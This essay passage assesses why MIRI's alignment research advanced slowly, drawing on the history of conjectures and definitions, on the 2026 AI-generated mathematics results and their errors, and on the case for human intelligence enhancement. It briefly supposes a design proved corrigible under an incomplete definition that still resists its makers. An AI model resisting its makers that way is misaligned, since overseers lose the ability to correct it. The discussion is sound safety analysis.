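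It took 85 years to show that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the continuum hypothesis. Cantor had shown that the whole numbers can't be paired off with all the decimals, so there are more decimals. In 1878 he conjectured that no collection has a size in between. Gödel showed in 1938 that this can't be disproved from the axioms, and in 1963 Paul Cohen, a newcomer from another branch of mathematics, showed that it can't be proved from them either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

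Some of MIRI's questions could end the same way. Several incompatible accounts of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently might meet every requirement researchers now place on such an account. Researchers could not choose between them by reasoning from those requirements alone, so they would have to add a new requirement and defend it.

Hilbert's program ended in a proof that its aim could not be met. In the early 1920s Hilbert proposed to write all of mathematics in a formal system and then prove, by reasoning too simple to doubt, that the system never leads to a contradiction. Early results were encouraging. In 1929, for example, Mojżesz Presburger gave such a proof for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Gödel's theorems, published in 1931, showed that no such proof is possible for any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

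John von Neumann worked on Hilbert's program, so it did not fail for lack of talent. Its aim was impossible, and abler people could only have discovered that sooner. The same may be true of parts of MIRI's agenda. Sawin and Demski proved that no computable method can meet one attractive set of demands on logical uncertainty. But Gödel needed a fairly exact statement of Hilbert's aim before he could refute it, and nobody can refute the broader goal of an agent that accepts correction until someone defines that goal exactly. Hilbert's program also left logicians with many of the tools that MIRI later used, including those behind Löb's theorem.

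### Why famous conjectures are a poor match

Wikipedia includes these conjectures partly because they were hard. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list misses many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades, since these had little time to become famous. Bergal notes the same bias, but adds that people may forget old conjectures that nobody ever solved, which would instead make the estimated waits too short.

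A made-up example shows how much fame can matter. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 questions, of which 90 are easy, with a half-life of 2 years, and 10 are hard, with a half-life of 100 years. After ten years, about 3 of the easy ones and 9 of the hard ones are still open. Someone who studied only those 12 would conclude that mathematical questions are usually very hard, although 90 of the original 100 were easy.

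Soares and Fallenstein chose MIRI's problems partly because they looked approachable, so the problems may have been more like the original 100 questions than like the 12 survivors. In that case, a decade without a solution raises the chance that a particular problem is one of the hard ones from 10 percent to 77 percent. But the half-lives in the example are for mathematicians in general, so a small or weak team could also fail to solve an easy problem.

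A more basic difference is that a conjecture is already a precise statement. MIRI had some precise questions, such as how long Critch's program must search for a proof, but more often its researchers were still looking for a statement to prove. Mathematicians also do a lot of this work. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician quoted in The Washington Post (2026), calls it a misconception that they just pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them.

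Physics World points out that solving a stated problem sometimes means inventing new mathematical objects, as Andrew Wiles did to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which anyone can understand but which went unproved for more than 350 years. The Weil conjectures, which relate the solutions of equations in ordinary numbers to their solutions in finite systems, are another case. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists them as posed in 1949 and proved in 1973. Alexander Grothendieck developed much of the theory behind that proof with the conjectures in mind, so he had a target while he looked for new concepts and could tell when they worked. For corrigibility, MIRI had only an incomplete list of requirements.

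### How long does a definition take?

There is no database of definitions like the one for conjectures. The table below lists five important definitions, with the year someone clearly asked for an exact account and the year someone gave the account that mathematicians adopted. Both years are matters of judgment.

| Concept | Who asked | Who answered | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical method | Hilbert and Ackermann, 1928 | Turing, 1936 | 8 years |
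| Amount of information | Ralph Hartley, 1928 | Shannon, 1948 | 20 years |
| Probability | Hilbert, 1900 | Kolmogorov, 1933 | 33 years |
| Random sequence | Richard von Mises, 1919 | Per Martin-Löf, 1966 | 47 years |
| Limit | George Berkeley, 1734 | Cauchy, 1821 | 87 years |

The median wait for a definition is 33 years. If definitions arrive at a constant rate that gives this median, the chance of getting one within ten years is about 19 percent. MIRI published its first agenda in 2014, so a median wait would end in 2047. Logical uncertainty also had a long wait, since Good had noticed the problem by 1950 and Garrabrant and his colleagues published their criterion 66 years later.

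Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and all five are successes. Philosophers have been trying to define knowledge since Plato and still disagree. A fair sample would include failures like that, so the true chance of success within a decade is probably below 19 percent.

The waits are also much longer if counted from when people first used the idea. In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the odds in games of chance, 279 years before Kolmogorov's definition. Like Cauchy, Kolmogorov therefore had a large body of correct results that his definition had to preserve, which MIRI lacked for corrigibility.

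Some definitions depended on earlier ones. Suppose a computer picks a point at random on a line one meter long. Each single point has a probability of zero, but the chance that the point lands in the first 30 centimeters is 30 percent, and adding up zeros doesn't give 30 percent. Kolmogorov avoided this problem by treating probability as a kind of size, like length, building on a theory of size that Henri Lebesgue had begun in 1902. An equally gifted person in 1850 would have had to invent that theory too.

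The search for a definition of randomness is especially close to MIRI's work. Von Mises thought that no betting system should be able to win on a random sequence, but he couldn't say which systems to allow. If every conceivable system counts, one of them always bets correctly by luck. Martin-Löf's definition uses only patterns that a computer could test for, so it had to come after Turing's definition of computability. Logical induction similarly rules out unlimited profits only for betting strategies that can be computed quickly.

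Once someone has the right definitions, the theorems may be easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes what might be his second-best result. The proof took only a few pages once he had replaced the usual axioms of a small subfield with slightly more general ones, which meant rewriting a dozen or so classical papers. Years of little visible progress can therefore end in a quick success, but they can just as easily end without a result.

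These comparisons suggest that the earlier worked example underestimated how hard MIRI's problems were. It started with a 40 percent chance that they were tractable for the team and a 10 percent chance that they were very hard for anyone. If we swap those two figures and change nothing else, the probability that the problems were very hard for anyone, given slow progress, is 45 percent instead of 15, and the probability of the ability explanation falls from about 15 percent to 11. The swap is only an illustration, and the people who resolved the problems in the table were themselves exceptional.

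### AI systems and stated problems

The half-life of a conjecture describes a period when people did nearly all the mathematics, and that period may now be over. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped mark about 100 problems posed by Paul Erdős as solved in the months after October 2025. The tools mostly found answers already in the literature, but in at least two cases a language model produced an original proof with little human input.

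Larger results followed in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which dates from 1946. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, as Fortune (2026) reported. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a formula moves the points of a space, and a certain measure of local stretching is the same nonzero number everywhere, then no two points land in the same place. In the counterexample, the measure is −2 everywhere, but three different points land in the same place.

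The problem stayed open for a long time because the counterexample was hard to find, though it is easy to check by direct calculation. How long a problem has been open is therefore a poor guide to how complicated its answer will be.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results from its model Astra. Experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. The model took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

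### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, in fields from algebra to logic. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives the average computation used as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. The release includes a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), said that a human who had done this would instantly win a Fields Medal.

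OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that full solutions are claimed for 63 percent of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those the model tried. At a half-life of 100 years, mathematicians would need almost nine years to solve 6 percent of a list of famous conjectures. The model took weeks, but the comparison is fair only if the 4,000 problems were about as hard as famous conjectures. OpenAI hasn't published the list of failures, which would help people judge that.

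Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* argues that impressive results show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds on important problems. Measuring the success rate requires choosing a fixed set of problems in advance and counting the failures too.

Some of the results are wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that one. By October 10 OpenAI had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI warns that results without a computer-checked proof may contain problems. About 42 percent of the main results have such a proof, written in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*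 (2026), expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to have errors, possibly serious.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians cared about. As of October 10, nobody had done this for the new results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a related issue with the Navier–Stokes solution. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem.

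Mathematicians can compare the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem with one they have agreed on for decades, but in alignment, most of the work would be making sure the formal statement is the right one. An AI system could correctly prove that a design is corrigible under some definition, and the design might still resist its makers if the definition missed something.

On October 26, after the release, OpenAI claimed solutions to three more problems, including a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. It has kept the third solution, a 1,147-page proof about the physics of elementary particles, private while five physicists decide whether they are convinced.

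### Could AI do the same for agent foundations?

None of the results that drew wide attention addresses a problem from MIRI's agenda, although the October release includes work in logic. AI has helped the field in smaller ways. For example, Levine used language models to write out open problems.

Nearly all the celebrated results began with a problem that someone could give to an AI system. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that one prompt covered most of the October problems and told the model to resolve each problem fully even if it was open. Researchers could try the same approach on the precise questions in agent foundations. Someone could give an AI system the question about Critch's program now and might have an answer within a day. The answer would please specialists but would not make a powerful AI system much safer.

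There are some signs that AI can pose questions as well as answer them. Several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the October questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. Posing a sharp question in an established field is still easier than inventing the concepts for a new one, since the established field already has definitions.

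Other mathematicians worry that AI will solve problems without producing new ideas. In an open letter in September, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that companies using open problems to test their models may close off lines of inquiry without yielding new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 of their colleagues had signed the letter by early October. This loss would be more serious in agent foundations, because MIRI wanted answers mainly for the understanding that would come with them.

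## Were the researchers not able enough?

More able researchers would probably have made faster progress on MIRI's problems. But the case for human enhancement depends on the stronger claim that nobody alive is able enough to solve alignment. MIRI's record can't establish that, because the most able people alive never worked there.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for enhancement in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With MIRI's record as evidence for the second step, the argument goes like this:

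1. Alignment can be solved in principle.
2. Very able people have tried to solve it and have got only a little of the way.
3. People at this level can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.
4. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to.

Yudkowsky and Soares find it very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice, though they call it the most promising of several options that deserve investment. They also don't expect a handful of enhanced geniuses to finish the work quickly. They think a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades, and that the AI companies would have to stop first.

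On the first step, they say only that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable to them. Nobody has proved whether it can be solved. If alignment turns out to be impossible, as the aim of Hilbert's program did, enhancement won't make it solvable.

MIRI's slow progress is evidence about people in general only if its researchers were close to the best alive. If much abler people are available, recruiting them is easier than enhancing anyone's abilities. So the more someone attributes the slow progress to this particular team's lack of ability, the less it supports enhancement.

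### How able was the team?

People who knew some of the researchers argued about this in 2025. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) criticized the campaign to slow AI development. In a forum discussion of the same title about the essay, a commenter from Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, was pessimistic about solving alignment. The commenter guessed at a 25 percent chance of success even with a century to build up the field, and didn't think the best agent foundations work of the past ten years was on track to be a clear tenth of what was needed.

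Another participant, whom the others call David, replied that a very small group had done this work. He considered its members very smart, smarter than himself, but not geniuses. He counted at most half a dozen living people as geniuses, each of whom has created or greatly advanced a whole field alone. His examples of genius were Terence Tao and the late William Thurston, who transformed the study of three-dimensional spaces. David can't tell the difference in ability between Garrabrant and Tao by talking to them. But he recalls that Garrabrant could, and that around 2015 Garrabrant said there was clearly a qualitative difference.

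David thought rapid progress on deep problems usually takes both someone at Tao's level and a hundred or more top researchers. He imagined a dozen people of Garrabrant's caliber at each of a dozen universities, and thought humanity hadn't yet made even a halfhearted attempt. Those 144 people would do 1,440 researcher-years in a decade, compared with MIRI's 50 or so. Under Cotton-Barratt's model, with the same illustrative limits as before, they would have about a 64 percent chance of solving a problem that MIRI had failed to solve, even if none of them were more able than Garrabrant.

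A third participant said it was "just incorrect" to deny that Garrabrant is a genius, and said the same of Eisenstat and, less confidently, Taylor. By genius, the participant meant someone who produces deep and original insights on important, difficult questions. The participant cited logical induction as evidence for Garrabrant, and many conversations and a result about "trolling" a mathematician as evidence for Eisenstat. With many natural ways of assigning probabilities, someone who chooses which true statements to prove to a reasoner, and in what order, can push the reasoner's confidence in an undecided claim up and down forever. Eisenstat prevented this by designing a reasoner that always keeps some fixed chance that the next statement it learns will be the claim itself, and the same for the claim's negation, so its confidence can't get too close to zero or one.

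When asked for something easier to check, this participant used a chess-style rating for mathematics and put Eisenstat perhaps 250 points above their own level. A chess player with that lead would score about 81 percent against the weaker player. Mathematicians have no such ratings, so this is still a personal impression, but the participant had worked through hard problems with Eisenstat.

Once David had explained his standard, the two disagreed mainly about how hard the problem is. The third participant thought it might take many hundreds of people at David's level, and that perhaps no group of living people could do it, because alignment requires a deep and fairly complete understanding of minds, which would be much harder than anything humanity has done. They also considered logical induction a brilliant insight but of little value for alignment. If that is right, MIRI's best result is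 evidence that its researchers were very able, but hardly any evidence that they were getting closer to a solution.

Another participant in the discussion thought a century of work at present human ability could be enough. They counted more of the past decade's work as progress, including findings about the inner workings of neural networks. One example was a better understanding of how a limited mind, which can't consider every possible program as AIXI does, can extrapolate from old data to new data. They also guessed that total spending on AI safety and governance over twenty years was less than the annual budget of about €1.2 billion at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. MIRI's spending from 2015 to mid-2024 would have run CERN for roughly two weeks. Even so, they would prefer to enhance people first, and were pessimistic mainly because there is so little time.

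These judgments are informal, and some come from people who know the researchers personally. More public measures are less favorable. One critic noted that Taylor, Garrabrant and Demski had only a few hundred academic citations each, and compared them to great graduate students. But citations mostly come from people working on similar questions, and very few academics were working on these.

Nobody in the discussion claimed that MIRI had tested what people at Tao's level could do. Those who think such people would also fail are relying on their own estimate of how hard minds are to understand, and MIRI's record adds little to that estimate.

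### Does more ability still help at the top?

Psychologists have studied whether differences in ability still matter within the top 1 percent. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, researchers gave a college entrance exam to gifted children of about 12 or 13 and followed them for decades. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues compared the top quarter of the top 1 percent with the bottom quarter. The top quarter had roughly three times the odds of earning a patent and five times the odds of publishing in science or engineering.

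On a standard IQ scale, typical members of these two groups would score roughly 145 and 136, so small differences near the top do seem to matter. But most people in both groups never earn a patent. If 5 percent of the lower group earned one, for example, tripling the odds would bring the upper group to only about 14 percent.

In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared people with the same level of degree to check whether higher scorers did better only because they stayed in school longer. Among 1,586 participants, higher scorers were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, whether they had stopped at a bachelor's degree or gone on to a doctorate. Comparing people by degree level does not rule out that higher scorers did better because they got into better graduate programs.

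Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) studied a group closer to MIRI's, about 4,700 people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of them were already far above the cutoff for the top 1 percent. Each extra point on the 42-point contest was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematics papers later and 4.5 percent more citations, which compounds to about 29 percent more papers and 55 percent more citations for ten extra points.

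Surroundings also mattered. Contestants from low-income countries later wrote about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, a gap as large as that associated with a difference of about 16 points on the contest. For MIRI, this means that a very able team could lose much of the benefit of its ability by working with little supervision or outside criticism.

These findings support only limited conclusions. They are correlations, and children who score well may also be more interested in mathematics or have better teachers. Papers and patents are also a poor stand-in for the rare idea that founds a field. Tests can miss people who go on to have such ideas. Lewis Terman, who started a similar study of gifted children in California in the 1920s, turned away two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics. No study can include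 people more able than anyone who has ever lived, the group Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

Still, the research gives some support to the weak version of the ability explanation. A team of people more like Tao would probably have produced more than MIRI's team did in the same time. The research doesn't show that there is a level of ability below which people produce nothing.

### A threshold or a gradient

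More ability might bring faster progress at every level, or there might be a threshold below which people make no progress however long they work. A threshold would support the strong version of the ability explanation, under which hiring more people of the same ability would not help.

MIRI's partial successes don't fit the idea that the whole agenda required a single threshold of ability. Its researchers developed logical induction, proved that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, and made slow but real progress on trust between agents. Sawin's impossibility theorem fits a gradient especially well. He was an exceptionally strong young mathematician and proved it quickly, roughly as one would expect if greater ability speeds up the work, at least on problems that someone has already stated exactly.

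Corrigibility fits the idea of an ability threshold better than logical uncertainty does, since years of work on it produced almost nothing that met the requirements. Each problem may have its own threshold, and the team may have been above the one for logical uncertainty and below the one for corrigibility. This is hard to test. Until someone solves corrigibility, we can't tell whether nobody has been able enough, the problem is badly defined, or a necessary experiment is missing.

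Ability may have only a gradual effect on each small step, but that can also look like a threshold over a long project. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution takes 50 steps and each must be right. Researchers might learn of a mistake only at the end, or they might find out at once and try that step again.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that all 50 are right with no checks | Average number of tries needed with a check at every step |
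|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 56 |
| 95% | 8% | 53 |
| 99% | 61% | 51 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 50 |

When nobody can check the steps, raising a researcher's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent turns near-certain failure into likely success. This is probably the most plausible form of the argument for enhancement, and it explains how MIRI could succeed on short problems and still have almost no chance on the long one. But the threshold in the table disappears when the steps can be checked, and the same improvement then saves only about five tries out of 56. The argument therefore depends on a lack of feedback as much as on a lack of ability.

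The illustration also assumes that the researchers can at least attempt each step. If a problem needs one idea that is beyond them, checking their work will only show that they keep failing. The shutdown problem may be like this, since MIRI's researchers could see that their designs failed.

### Knowing when a solution is real

The third step of the argument is the most original. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people's belief that they have a solution isn't good evidence that they do, because people aren't intelligent enough. They want researchers who would notice when they were rationalizing and would stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't. Such researchers could still make many mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident in an unfamiliar subject.

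A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed solutions is right, and a good researcher accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the researcher accepts 90 that are right and 495 that are wrong, so only about 15 percent of the accepted proposals are right. To raise that to 99 percent, the researcher could accept no more than about 1 in 11,000 of the wrong proposals.

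One way to make accepted proposals right more than 99 percent of the time is to make the researcher several hundred times harder to fool. Another is to require four researchers to agree. That would work if their mistakes were unrelated, though they would also reject about a third of the good proposals. But people who learned the subject from each other make many of the same mistakes. This is partly because of how people in a field recruit and argue, and raising everyone's intelligence might not fix it.

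Einstein and von Neumann are interesting examples here, because both made the kind of mistake that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. In 1936 Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves don't exist. An anonymous referee, the physicist Howard Robertson, found an error. Einstein withdrew the paper angrily, but he later accepted that the argument was wrong and published a corrected version. In 1932 von Neumann offered a proof that many physicists took to rule out any deeper theory that would remove the randomness from quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that it relied on an unjustified assumption, but few noticed until John Bell made a similar criticism in 1966. (Some historians think von Neumann had claimed less than his readers believed.)

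Both cases support the third step, since they show that even the most gifted people can be confidently wrong. But they make the fourth step less certain, because ability didn't protect Einstein or von Neumann from overconfidence, and somebody less famous found the problem each time. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people even more able than that. But it isn't clear that people's judgment about their own ideas keeps improving with their ability to have them. Weather forecasters, for example, are good at judging their own uncertainty largely because they find out the next day whether it rained.

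MIRI's researchers were good at rejecting bad designs. The 2015 paper on corrigibility reported that none of its proposals worked, and MIRI never announced a solution to alignment that later failed. They were worse at judging whether a whole line of research would succeed, as Soares's optimism about the private project in 2019 showed. So the third step looks stronger for broad judgments, where nobody could state a test, than for particular designs.

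### "Augment harder"

In an online exchange with Kosoy, Yudkowsky was blunter about what present-day researchers can do. Kosoy had grouped him with people who hope to solve alignment on paper, and he replied that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work either. He thought guessing the answer would be impossibly hard, even with some safe experiments on weaker systems, so humanity should back off and augment its intelligence. When Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve the problem, Yudkowsky said they could do it however they liked, once they were "past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work." He had guesses of his own, but said any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder."

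A commenter named Peter objected that this would harm agent foundations as a field. He didn't think any science had required newcomers to work out the foundations for themselves. Many twentieth-century physicists couldn't have derived the basics of quantum mechanics or general relativity, but they did useful work once someone had taught them. Peter allowed that Yudkowsky might be holding back ideas because they were dangerous or weren't much use.

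Another participant, Ben, defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that he had written more than a million words on how to approach the problem. A skeptic called Said asked whether anyone had read all of it and now understood how Yudkowsky would tackle alignment. Kosoy had worked with MIRI for about eight years and still seemed to have misunderstood Yudkowsky. Ben's best guess at someone who did understand was Soares, and he credited Wei Dai and Garrabrant with understanding enough to make progress on particular questions. He thought so few people had successfully taken up Yudkowsky's approach mainly because nobody had a superintelligence to study.

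Peter's objection is strong, and MIRI's history supports it. Garrabrant found logical induction, MIRI's best result, partly by building on Demski's and Taylor's work. If Yudkowsky requires a group to need no hints, Garrabrant would have failed his test. But Yudkowsky is asking for people he could trust with a superintelligence on the first try, and someone can be capable of useful research and still fall short of that.

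The exchange also leaves open how anyone would know when researchers had been augmented enough. Enhanced researchers might wrongly believe that they never expect something to work when it won't. They could build a record by predicting results in other difficult fields, where the outcomes would reveal their mistakes. A perfect record there would be encouraging, but alignment might be different enough that they would still misjudge what works.

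One critic thought Yudkowsky had reinvented, in a worse form, OpenAI's plan to leave alignment research to future AI systems, since people could control an AI far more tightly than they could decently control an enhanced human. Another participant answered that enhancement would add intelligence to people who presumably already had ordinary human values, while OpenAI's plan requires giving those values to systems that are already intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction, saying that an AI able to solve a problem as deep as alignment would already be dangerous and that people would have no way to check its proposals. The worry about danger is more pressing now that AI systems can prove difficult theorems, though people can check a proof in ways they can't yet check a plan for alignment.

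Ordinary people would have trouble checking an enhanced researcher's solution too, so they would have to trust the researcher's motives and judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone might try to seize power this way. They would increase intelligence slowly, choose people who were already visibly altruistic, and put them in a well-designed institution. But MIRI's difficulties with recruiting, secrecy and criticism suggest that such an institution would be hard to design, even for people who cared deeply about getting it right.

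Enhancement could also speed up the wrong work. In the 2025 discussion, one person expected smarter people to advance AI capabilities faster than alignment, unless only alignment researchers were enhanced. Others disagreed about how long enhancement would take. One offered to bet against anyone who thought it was centuries away, and another found 25 years plausible. Children selected or edited as embryos would need about two decades to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't win a race against AI companies, so they want to stop the race first. If governments agreed to a halt of several decades, ordinary researchers would have those decades too, and letting them keep trying would take very few resources.
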